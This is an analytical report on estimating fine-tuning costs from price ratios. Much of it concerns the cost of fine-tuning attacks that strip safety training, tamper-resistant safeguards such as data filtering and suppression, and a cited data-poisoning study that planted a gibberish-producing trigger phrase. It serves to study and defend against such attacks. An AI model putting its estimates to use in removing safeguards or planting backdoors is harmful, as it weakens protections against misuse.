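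The number of tokens can be very large. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each, for a total of about 320,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer, the model would have generated 160 million tokens, about 600 times the number of training tokens in the 2023 job on GPT-4.

With LoRA, sampling takes 2N operations per token and training just over 4N, so sampling accounts for about a third of the arithmetic. But if sampling uses the chips three to five times less efficiently, as Erdil estimates, it accounts for roughly 60% to 70% of the chip time. At Thinking Machines' prices, sampling makes up 38% of the cost on Inkling and 51% on Qwen3.8-27B for 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. The share rises if the customer trains on only some of the answers.

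The inference price ratio should therefore work better for reinforcement learning than for ordinary fine-tuning, since inference makes up a large part of the reinforcement learning bill. Suppose sampling and training each account for half the bill on the cheaper model, and the price ratios are those between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are 30 for output and 11.25 for training. The same job on the stronger model would cost 20.6 times as much. Using the output ratio of 30 would overestimate this by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

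LoRA also suits reinforcement learning particularly well. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible. It attributes this to how little information each scored answer provides, perhaps one bit if the score is only right or wrong. The 320,000 answers would provide 320,000 bits, while LoRA at rank 1 adds about 3 million weights to the model used in the experiment. Training a stronger model for this kind of job is therefore unlikely to require as much memory as full fine-tuning.

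However, the number of tokens is harder to predict than in ordinary fine-tuning, because it depends on the length of the model's answers, which can change during training. Sampling and training costs both fall by nearly half if the stronger model solves the same problems in half as many tokens, and both rise if it reasons at greater length. A ratio of prices per token doesn't account for these changes.

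## Whether a stronger model needs more training to change

The ratio estimate's third assumption is that the stronger model needs as many training tokens as the cheaper one. A price list cannot confirm this because it gives only the price per token.

Suppose the furniture shop needs three passes over its file before GPT-4.1 mini answers in the right style, but GPT-4.1 needs only one. The shop paid $3 to train GPT-4.1 mini, so the price ratio of five gives an estimate of $15 for GPT-4.1, but the actual cost is $5. If GPT-4.1 needed nine passes, the cost would be $45. In both cases the ratio gives the correct price per token, and the error comes from the number of passes.

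Researchers who study fine-tuning attacks often measure training in steps instead of tokens. A step is one update of the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare, because 1,000 steps on batches of 30,000 tokens take ten times as much computing as 1,000 steps on batches of 3,000.

### The scaling exponent

The Effective Altruism Forum post on tamper resistance, which considered an attacker with $10,000, uses a simple formula for how the cost of undoing a safeguard grows with a model's size:

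C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. The scaling exponent k determines how fast the cost grows with model size. When the model doubles in size, the cost rises by a factor of 1.4 if k is 0.5, doubles if k is 1, and quadruples if k is 2.

The post starts from a cost of about $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model with 700 billion, which is 100 times as large, the formula gives:

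| k | Training tokens needed, compared with the smaller model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a tenth as many | $2,000 |
| 1 | the same number | $20,000 |
| 2 | 100 times as many | $2 million |

The middle column assumes that the cost per token grows in proportion to model size, which is roughly true for dense models. The cost per token then accounts for a factor of 100 in every row, and the amount of training accounts for the rest.

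The ratio estimate in effect assumes that k is 1. It is too high if k is lower than 1 and too low if k is higher, and the error grows with the difference in size between the two models. At k = 0.5, the estimate is 1.4 times too high if the stronger model is twice as large as the weaker one, and ten times too high if it is 100 times as large.

For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether the formula should use active or total parameters. If undoing a safeguard costs $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters and k = 1, doing so on Kimi K3 would cost about $3,000 based on its 104 billion active parameters, or $80,000 based on its 2.8 trillion total parameters. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but the amount of training needed could depend on either.

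There is also a limit to how high k can be over a wide range of model sizes. According to the post, nobody would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. A common rule for pretraining is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times as large then gets ten times as many tokens, each costing ten times as much, so pretraining cost grows with the square of model size. If k stayed above 2, undoing the safeguard would eventually cost more than pretraining.

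### Larger models learn from fewer examples

The main reason to expect a k below 1 is that larger models tend to learn more from each example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on pretraining, larger models needed fewer tokens and steps than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate and summarise text. This formula fitted their results well:

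loss = A ÷ (N^α × D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, α and β measure how much a larger model and more examples help, and A and E are constants that depend on the task. If N grows and the loss stays the same, D has to shrink in proportion to N^(α/β). Each example costs more on a larger model, in proportion to N, so the scaling exponent is:

k = 1 − α/β

If α were 0.1 and β were 0.2, a model four times as large would need half as many examples and cost twice as much to fine-tune, so k would be 0.5.

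Zhang and colleagues found that α was clearly larger than β with LoRA. That makes k negative, so a larger model would be cheaper to fine-tune to a given loss even though each example costs more. Full fine-tuning usually had a much higher β, which brings k closer to 1.

A negative k probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning attacks. In translation, a larger model needs less fine-tuning partly because it already translates better and has less left to learn. It has no such advantage when the goal is to undo safety training, which a developer may have applied just as thoroughly to the larger model. The formula also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's results poorly in some cases, particularly with LoRA on English–Chinese translation, and the exponents varied a lot between tasks.

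*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers larger models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on mathematical reasoning. Larger models consistently learned more from the same data, but the gains from added size shrank considerably beyond 32 billion parameters. If the amount of training needed stops falling at some size, k rises to 1 beyond that size, and an exponent measured on small models would underestimate the cost for the largest ones.

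Experiments on data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in someone else's training data, point to a k of about 1. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

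If models of every size need the same number of examples, then k = 1, since each example costs more to process on a larger model. But the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, which could have diluted the effect of the planted documents. If it did, the larger models must have learned more from each planted document to reach the same result, and they might have needed fewer without the extra text.

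Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggest that dilution matters little. On the Llama model, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, these experiments varied the amount of data, not the size of the model. Souly and colleagues also tested only fairly simple behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones would take more examples.

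### Safeguards that take longer to undo

Developers can also make a model harder to change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Most earlier safeguards trained a finished model to hide or suppress what it had learned, and several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo them. The filtered models had never learned most of the material, and they withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

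The $200 starting figure in the forum post comes from this experiment. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, so $200 implies a price of about $6 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run would have cost about $68.

The estimate is also for an attack that the safeguard survived, so a successful attack using only fine-tuning would cost more, by an unknown amount. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences held when they combined fine-tuning with another method, so an attacker who can also use other methods might spend less.

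The filtering greatly increased the amount of fine-tuning needed, which shows that a safeguard can raise C₀, the cost at a given size. We can't infer from this whether k is high, because all of these models were the same size. If a safeguard multiplies the cost by 30 for small and large models alike, k stays the same, and the ratio estimate still works as long as both models have that safeguard.

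The estimate is badly wrong when only one of the two models has a safeguard that resists fine-tuning. Suppose removing the safeguard takes 300 steps on an older model and 10,000 steps on a newer one, and each step costs ten times as much on the newer model. The price ratio puts the newer model's total cost at ten times the older model's. The real cost is about 333 times as high, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 33.

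### Cost as a share of pretraining

Each step takes more computing on a larger model, so larger models can look better defended than smaller ones even if their safeguards are no stronger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) adjusted for this by dividing the computing an attack used by the computing used to pretrain the model. They studied attacks that add misleading text to a prompt without changing the model's weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

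The tests covered two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most were classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of words, size made no clear difference.

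Howe and colleagues then trained the models on examples of the attacks (adversarial training). Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computing overall because each round took more. That corresponds to a k between 0 and 1, though here k describes the defender's computing. Attackers kept the advantage at every size, meaning that attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and if that trend continued, very large models could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend.

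If an attack needs the same share of pretraining computing at every model size, k depends on how the developer trained the models. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining a model twice as large took twice as much computing, and k would be 1. If a developer instead uses 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the size quadruples the computing for pretraining, and k would be 2. In these experiments, attacks on larger models usually needed a larger share, which implies a k above 1 for Pythia.

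Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied the same kind of measure to fine-tuning. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models, they filtered medical text out of the pretraining data by document or by token. For comparison, they used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts how a finished model processes a topic. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model to the level of one trained on all the data.

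Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, but this doesn't show that they were cheaper to change. Rathi and Radford increased the pretraining data along with the size of the model, so the falling share shows only that k was below 2. The cost in dollars could still have grown faster than the size of the model.

The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the strongest form of filtering and two-thirds as many as undoing document filtering.

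### Measurements of the exponent

The forum post found no published measurements of how tamper resistance scales with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since published token counts for four safeguards on models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, which is enough to calculate k. They also used medical knowledge as the stand-in, and counted the tokens of medical text needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size.

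They compared four safeguards: document filtering, token filtering, RMU applied to a model trained on document-filtered data, and their own method, suppression. Suppression combines document filtering with regular steps during pretraining that make the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Safeguard | Tokens to undo, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo, 1.03 billion parameters | Cost on larger model ÷ cost on smaller | k |
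|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 49 | 1.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the token counts, assuming that the cost per token grows in proportion to model size. The larger model is 9.1 times the size of the smaller one, so a ratio estimate would multiply the cost by 9.1 for all four safeguards. That estimate is too high by a factor of 1.3 for document filtering and too low by a factor of 5.4 for suppression.

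Glarou and Jaggi filtered out more tokens and weakened the suppression for the largest model, to keep its general performance comparable with the others. Between 113 million and 521 million parameters, where the settings stayed the same, k is 0.9 for document filtering, 1.0 for RMU, 1.1 for token filtering and 1.9 for suppression, so the change in settings doesn't explain why suppression scales so differently.

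All of these safeguards took very little compute to undo. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 13 seconds on an H100 running at full speed. A k of 1.8 is useful to defenders only if it holds for much larger models. Extending the trend to 700 billion parameters gives 300 to 400 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used on a model a hundredth of that size. But 700 billion is 680 times the size of the largest model tested, and Glarou and Jaggi warn that their results don't establish the trend for larger models or for subjects other than medicine. They also pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

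Even suppression gets easier to undo in larger models when the training needed is measured as a share of pretraining. Undoing it took 0.017% of the number of tokens used in pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. Over the same range, the attacker's total cost rose by a factor of 49. That total is what matters to an attacker with a fixed budget. The share is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train a new model instead.

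The value of k also depends on what the fine-tuning has to achieve. In these experiments, a larger unfiltered model was better at medicine, so a larger filtered model had more to learn to match it. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the cost of reaching the same loss at every size. An attacker with one task in mind also needs a fixed level of ability, which a larger model may reach with less training. The exponents in the table may be too high for such an attacker.

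Studies differ too much in their methods for their results to be combined into an estimate of k for larger models. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack, reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, 6.7 times the size, withstood 305 million. Fitting a line to these two results gives a k above 5, but the gap is much more likely to come from the different subjects, filters and tests than from model size.

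### Safeguards don't appear in the price

A safeguard built into the weights can greatly change how much fine-tuning a model needs without changing what it costs to run. One of Glarou and Jaggi's four models with 1.03 billion parameters takes about 20 times as much fine-tuning to change as another. All four would take about the same computing per token, so a seller would have no reason to charge different prices for them.

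The error can be even larger when the cheaper and the stronger model have different safeguards. Changing the largest model with suppression takes 16 times as many tokens as changing the smallest model with document filtering, so the ratio estimate is 16 times too low. If the smallest model has suppression and the largest has document filtering, the estimate is nearly four times too high.

Zhan and colleagues avoided most of this problem because they had already fine-tuned GPT-4. Their success shows only that the training was enough, though, and GPT-4 might have needed less. To estimate the cost for a model that nobody outside the company has fine-tuned, one would need to know how its safeguards compare with those of the cheaper model. If both models have similar safeguards that resemble filtering or RMU, Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that assuming equal training adds an error of less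 than a factor of 1.5 when one model is nine times larger than the other, at least for small models. If the new model has a stronger kind of safeguard, the estimate could easily be ten times too low.

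## Costs the ratio leaves out

The fourth assumption is that every other cost stays the same when a fine-tuning job moves to a stronger model. The ratio affects only the price of training, so a large error in the ratio may barely change the total if most of the money goes on data and labour. Even a perfect ratio is of little use if the company won't sell fine-tuning of the stronger model.

### How much the ratio matters to the total

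In the 2023 estimate, data and labour cost $180, and training would have cost $2.11 at GPT-3.5's price. For a model that costs r times as much to train, the total is:

total = $180 + $2.11 × r

Elasticity measures how sensitive the total is to the ratio. It is the percentage change in the total divided by the percentage change in the ratio, and here it equals the share of the total that goes on training:

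elasticity = $2.11 × r ÷ ($180 + $2.11 × r)

| Ratio | Training | Total | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $182 | 0.01 |
| 11.25 | $24 | $204 | 0.12 |
| 30 | $63 | $243 | 0.26 |
| 100 | $211 | $391 | 0.54 |

Raising the ratio from 30 to 33 raises the total cost by only 2.6%. Replacing 30 with 11.25, the ratio of OpenAI's later training prices, lowers the ratio by 62.5% and the total by 16%. The ratio applies only to the training bill. Multiplying the whole GPT-3.5 bill of $182 by 30 would give about $5,460, more than 22 times Zhan and colleagues' estimate.

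The elasticity approaches 1 as training makes up more of the total cost. Repeated attempts raise it because they all use the same data. At the estimated GPT-4 price, ten attempts would cost $632 in training, and the elasticity would be 0.78. A longer training file has less effect because it costs more to write as well as to train on.

Cheap data also raises the elasticity. In the *Balancing the Budget* example, training on 10,000 examples cost $1.75, while labelling them would cost at least $5,000 if people did it and as little as $10 if an AI model did. Training would cost $52.50 on a model 30 times as expensive to train, which makes the elasticity 0.01 with the $5,000 labels and 0.84 with the $10 labels. The ratio's accuracy therefore matters a great deal when an AI model labels the data, but hardly at all when people do.

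### Data

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The furniture shop already has 500 old replies, but someone has to check that they are good enough to imitate. At a minute per reply and $17 an hour, checking them costs $142. Training on the replies costs $15 on GPT-4.1 and $3 on GPT-4.1 mini, so moving to the stronger model multiplies the training cost by five but raises the total cost by only 8%.

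AI has made much of this work cheaper. Microsoft offers a tool that uses several AI agents to write training examples from a customer's documents. Reinforcement learning can do without example answers because it learns from scores. Google Cloud suggests dozens to a few hundred prompts for it, compared with hundreds to thousands of labelled examples for ordinary fine-tuning. The scores can come from another AI model, an option described in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

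Reinforcement learning mostly moves the cost from people to computing. Amazon, which sells it as a service, says the method needs "massive compute". The computing cost grows with the price of the model, so the ratio matters more than it would for fine-tuning on examples written by people.

Cheap examples can also be poor. Google advises customers that the quality of examples matters more than the quantity, and an AI model can't reliably write examples of something it doesn't know how to do. A stronger model may need different examples. If GPT-4.1 already writes better replies than the shop's staff, training it on the staff's old replies could make it worse, and the shop would have to pay for better ones.

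### Skill and failed attempts

Paid services now do much of the technical work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) says customers can improve a model without deep expertise in machine learning. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but the instructions for such services do require little of the customer. Google automatically sets the number of passes through the training file based on its size, and recommends leaving every setting at its default for the first job.

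Someone who rents chips gets less of this help, and may then need more skill to fine-tune a larger model. A small model fits on one chip, but Inkling has to be split across dozens, which is harder to engineer. If a specialist at $100 an hour needs one extra day to set it up, that adds $800, over three times the whole 2023 estimate. The ratio estimate would leave out this cost because it treats the labour as the same for both models.

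AI assistants can suggest settings and find mistakes in a file, but they can't recover the training time spent on a failed attempt. OpenAI told customers in 2024 that success depends on a clear purpose, a way to evaluate the results, the right technique and a willingness to keep trying. Each further try costs more on a stronger model, so the total cost rises even if the number of tries stays the same.

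One way to limit this cost is to use checkpoints, which are copies of the model that Google can save after each pass. If the shop wants to compare one, two and three passes over its 200,000-token file, it can run a single three-pass job and test all three checkpoints. At Google's price of $10 per million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash, that job costs $6, while three separate jobs would cost $12.

The shop can also practise on a cheaper model. Five attempts on GPT-4.1 mini and one on GPT-4.1 cost $30, compared with $75 for five attempts on GPT-4.1. This saves money only if what works on the small model also works on the large one. OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 might need more work than GPT-3.5 suggests that it sometimes won't.

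### Testing and upkeep

Zhan and colleagues' total doesn't include the cost of testing. Members of the team judged the results and ran several standard benchmarks, but they didn't give a cost for that work.

Only part of the cost of testing rises with the price of the model. Suppose the shop tries its new chatbot on 100 questions, each with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer. At OpenAI's prices for fine-tuned copies, generating the answers costs 14 cents on GPT-4.1 mini and 51 cents on GPT-4.1. Paying an employee $17 an hour to spend a minute reading each answer costs $28 for either model.

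An AI grader could replace most of the reading. At Google Cloud's prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, grading the 100 answers would cost about four cents, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer. Google can run such an evaluation automatically when a fine-tuning job finishes, and in April Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as graders for reinforcement learning. The shop would still want a person to read some answers, since a grader can make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

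By 2026, AI had made writing examples and judging results much cheaper, and paid services had reduced the skill needed for ordinary jobs. If these changes cut the $180 in the 2023 estimate by 90%, the total would be $81 at a ratio of 30 and $42 at the later ratio of 11.25. Using 30 instead of 11.25 made the original total 19% too high, but it would make this one almost twice the correct figure.

A business also has to keep its fine-tuned model working. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares the model to a private version of a program that somebody else keeps updating, which is cheap to make but expensive to maintain. When the seller retires the original model, the customer has to fine-tune and test a new one. If that happens every 18 months, a customer who needs the chatbot for three years pays for fine-tuning twice. The 2023 estimate covers one job and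 no upkeep, which is reasonable for an experiment but not for a business.

### Permission to fine-tune

For a closed model, a customer also needs the company's permission. The company can refuse a training file, limit fine-tuning to approved customers, or stop selling it.

After Zhan and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, the company added filters for some harmful material. The team then found fine-tuning more difficult, although their own training examples still passed. The filters didn't change the price per token, but a filter raises the expected cost by making some jobs fail, and a customer whose file never passes can't buy the result at any price.

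Getting approval can take time even when the customer's purpose is harmless. In June 2026, when Google was offering fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only to selected customers, Dev_Team1 asked in *Allowlist request* for a project to be approved. Dev_Team1 had the training file ready but was told to contact a sales representative. Whatever the ratio between the models' prices, if an employee paid $30 an hour spends two days applying for access, that adds $480, about twice the entire 2023 estimate.

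OpenAI went furthest and began closing its service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the 2023 estimate, on October 23, 2026, so customers can no longer train or run either one through OpenAI. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still have a training price.

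According to tianpan.co, OpenAI's stated reason was that newer models follow instructions well enough for prompting to be cheaper and faster in most cases. The arithmetic supports this for a small business. The furniture shop could add 2,000 tokens of sample replies to every prompt instead of fine-tuning. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $0.10 per million tokens for cached input, the samples would add $0.0002 to each answer, apart from a small storage charge. They would cost $15, the price of fine-tuning GPT-4.1, only after 75,000 answers. That could explain a fall in demand for fine-tuning, though OpenAI may have had other reasons too.

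### What other companies still sell

Microsoft kept a restricted way to fine-tune some OpenAI models. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training those two models. In May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement learning on GPT-5 out of preview but kept access "gated". GPT-5 is no longer close to OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI will remove the original version from its own service on December 11.

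Google sells more fine-tuning than its rivals, but its late November price list has no training price for any of its newest models, the Gemini 4 series. Ordinary fine-tuning costs $10 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $25 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using standard output prices, the ratio estimate for Gemini 4 Argon is about $27 when calculated from Gemini 3.8 Flash and $50 when calculated from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

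That could change, because Google has added fine-tuning to earlier models some time after their release. In April 2026 Google didn't yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3.x model, and a customer asked for a timetable on its developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. By November it was selling fine-tuning of four Gemini 3 models, all from the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

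Anthropic has offered even less. In 2024 it made only its smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku, available for fine-tuning, and only through Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as the only Claude model in July 2026, but that entry was already out of date. The rules in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* barred customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on Haiku after March 10, and Amazon withdrew the model on September 10 in Oregon, the only region where it had sold Haiku fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore appears to have no model on public sale for fine-tuning.

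### Where an estimate is still needed

The 2023 estimate was needed only until OpenAI published a fine-tuning price for GPT-4. The strongest closed models of late 2026 may never have a fine-tuning price. An estimate for any GPT-6 model is a guess at what OpenAI would charge if it reversed its decision not to offer fine-tuning.

Once a few companies sell fine-tuning of an open-weight model, you can usually look up the price instead of estimating it. At Fireworks' listed price, fine-tuning Kimi K3 on the furniture shop's 600,000 training tokens would cost $19.53. Looking it up is also safer, because some prices follow no obvious rule. Google charges $8.46 per million tokens to fine-tune Qwen 3 14B but $6.57 for Qwen 3 32B, which is more than twice the size.

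Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government might want to know how much it would cost other people to fine-tune it. But the ratio estimate needs an inference price, which an unreleased model often doesn't have. Unless the developer already sells access to the model or has announced a price, someone has to guess the price first, which adds another source of error.

The other case is a closed model whose weights might leak or be stolen. Such a model may well have an inference price, but whoever had the weights would train it on their own or rented chips, so their cost would not include the developer's profit margin. Suppose a closed model sells for ten times the price of an open-weight one, and the margins are 75% on the closed model and 20% on the open one. The closed model then costs only about 3.1 times as much to run, so an estimate based on the price ratio would overstate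 the training cost by a factor of 3.2, even if training costs were exactly proportional to running costs.

The cost of access in this case depends on who is paying. Stealing the weights could cost a thief far more than fine-tuning them. If the theft cost $1 million, paying $63 instead of $24 for training would not affect whether the thief could afford the plan. If the thief then published the weights, others could download them for free, and the cost of training would matter again for them.

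## Other ways to estimate the cost, and forecasts of it

The 2023 job on GPT-4 used 263,229 training tokens. There are two other ways to estimate the cost of a job that size on an open-weight model. One is to look up what a seller charges for training. The other is to calculate how much chip time the job's arithmetic requires and multiply that by a rental price. Kimi K3 is a good model for comparing the methods because its size, inference price and training price are all public.

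### One job, three methods

Fireworks charges $32.55 per million tokens to train Kimi K3, so the job costs:

263,229 × $32.55 ÷ 1,000,000 = $8.57

The compute estimate uses the usual six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and an H100 chip running at about 30% of its full speed does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fireworks rents that chip for $8 an hour:

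6 × 104 billion × 263,229 = 1.64 × 10¹⁷ operations

1.64 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) = 547 seconds

547 ÷ 3,600 × $8 = $1.22

The ratio estimate starts from the training price of another model. Fireworks sells both inference and training for four others, which give these estimates for the same job on Kimi K3:

| Starting model | Using output prices | Using input prices |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | $13.08 | $8.22 |
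| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $16.39 | $13.11 |
| Muse Spark Open | $17.26 | $11.74 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | $70.20 | $46.80 |

Seven of the eight estimates are too high. The other, based on GLM 5.3 and input prices, is within about 4% of the real price, but nobody could have known in advance that it was the one to trust.

The list price is seven times the compute estimate, mainly because the compute estimate covers only the time chips spend on arithmetic and leaves out the cost of renting enough chips to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, which requires at least 70 H100s, or 72 in whole servers. Those 72 chips would finish the arithmetic in under eight seconds, but they cost $576 an hour. A customer who rented them for half an hour, mostly to load the model, would pay $288. Fireworks also rents the H200, which has more memory, for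 the same $8 an hour, and using it would cut that bill by a third or more.

Fireworks can charge $8.57 because it can spread the cost of the machines over many jobs. The list price also includes its profit. At $32.55 per million tokens, training Kimi K3 on chips running at about 4% of full speed would bring in as much as renting those chips out. At higher speeds, training is more profitable.

It would be convenient if list prices were always seven times the compute estimate, but they aren't. For the same job on three models at Fireworks, the multiple ranges from 3.4 to 16:

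| Model | Active parameters | Compute estimate | List price | List price ÷ compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | $0.32 | $1.08 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | $1.22 | $8.57 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 3 billion | $0.04 | $0.56 | 16 |

The multiple is higher for the two mixture-of-experts models, as one would expect if Fireworks charges for the memory they occupy. This evidence is crude, but someone who knew only the two Qwen prices could have used it to estimate Kimi K3's price at about $4 to $20, by multiplying the model's compute estimate by 3.4 and by 16. The real price falls within that range, whereas all four ratio estimates from output prices are too high.

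All three methods require the number of training tokens. Beyond that, they depend on different information:

| Method | What it requires | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| List price | A company that sells training for the model | What a customer pays |
| Compute | Active parameters, chip speed and chip rental price | The least the job could cost on busy chips |
| Ratio | Two inference prices and one training price | A guess at what a seller would charge |

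The compute estimate can be far off if one of its inputs is wrong. Using Kimi K3's total parameters instead of its active ones would give $32.76, and using a chip price of $2 an hour, which other sellers have offered, would give 30 cents. The parameter count of a closed model is usually secret, so the compute estimate can't be used for GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no list price for training that model either, which leaves only the inference price ratio.

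### How errors combine

A ratio estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities. Suppose there are three, and each true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the guess and three times the guess. The total would be off by a factor of 27 only if all three guesses were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction. Independent errors will often partly cancel.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the combined error easy to calculate. For independent errors of a, b and c:

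ln(combined factor) = √((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)²)

The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so three errors of a factor of 3 combine to 1.10 × √3 = 1.90, or a factor of 6.7. This is again a two-in-three range. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range extends to a factor of about 42 in each direction.

The largest error accounts for most of the combined error. Errors of a factor of 3, 1.5 and 1.2 combine to a factor of 3.3, so removing the two smaller ones would barely narrow the range.

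The 23 comparisons with published prices give a rough size for the largest error. Their typical error, calculated from the same kind of squared logarithms, is a factor of about 3, which covers the first two assumptions together. If both models have similar safeguards, uncertainty about the amount of training might be a factor of 1.5, bringing the total to 3.2. If the new model might have a much stronger safeguard, and the uncertainty about training is a factor of 10, the total is about 13, and finding a better price ratio is not worth the effort.

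The formula is too optimistic when errors with a common cause push the estimate in the same direction. For example, if a model is much larger than expected from its price, its training price and the number of chips needed to hold it could both be higher than estimated. Other errors offset each other. A company might charge a premium for its best model, which makes the estimate too high, and also give that model the most resistant safeguards, which makes the estimate too low.

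The cost is therefore better given as a range than as a single figure. Starting from GPT-4.1, the ratio estimate for fine-tuning GPT-6.2 Astra is $125 per million tokens, or $33 for the 263,229-token job. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, the range is about $10 to $106. Adding $180 for data and labour, as in the 2023 estimate, brings the total to about $190 to $286.

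An order-of-magnitude estimate is enough when every figure in the range leads to the same decision. An individual could afford the training at $10 or at $106, so a better estimate wouldn't change Zhan and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-4. But suppose a developer estimates that removing a safeguard costs $15,000 and wants to stop anyone with $10,000 to spend. With the same uncertainty, the true cost could be anywhere from about $4,700 to $48,000. The developer would need an actual price, or a trial run, to know whether the safeguard would stop them.

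### How fast AI gets cheaper

Any estimate also goes out of date. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. It also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an even wider spread within mathematics, with yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of problems and 3.2-fold on another.

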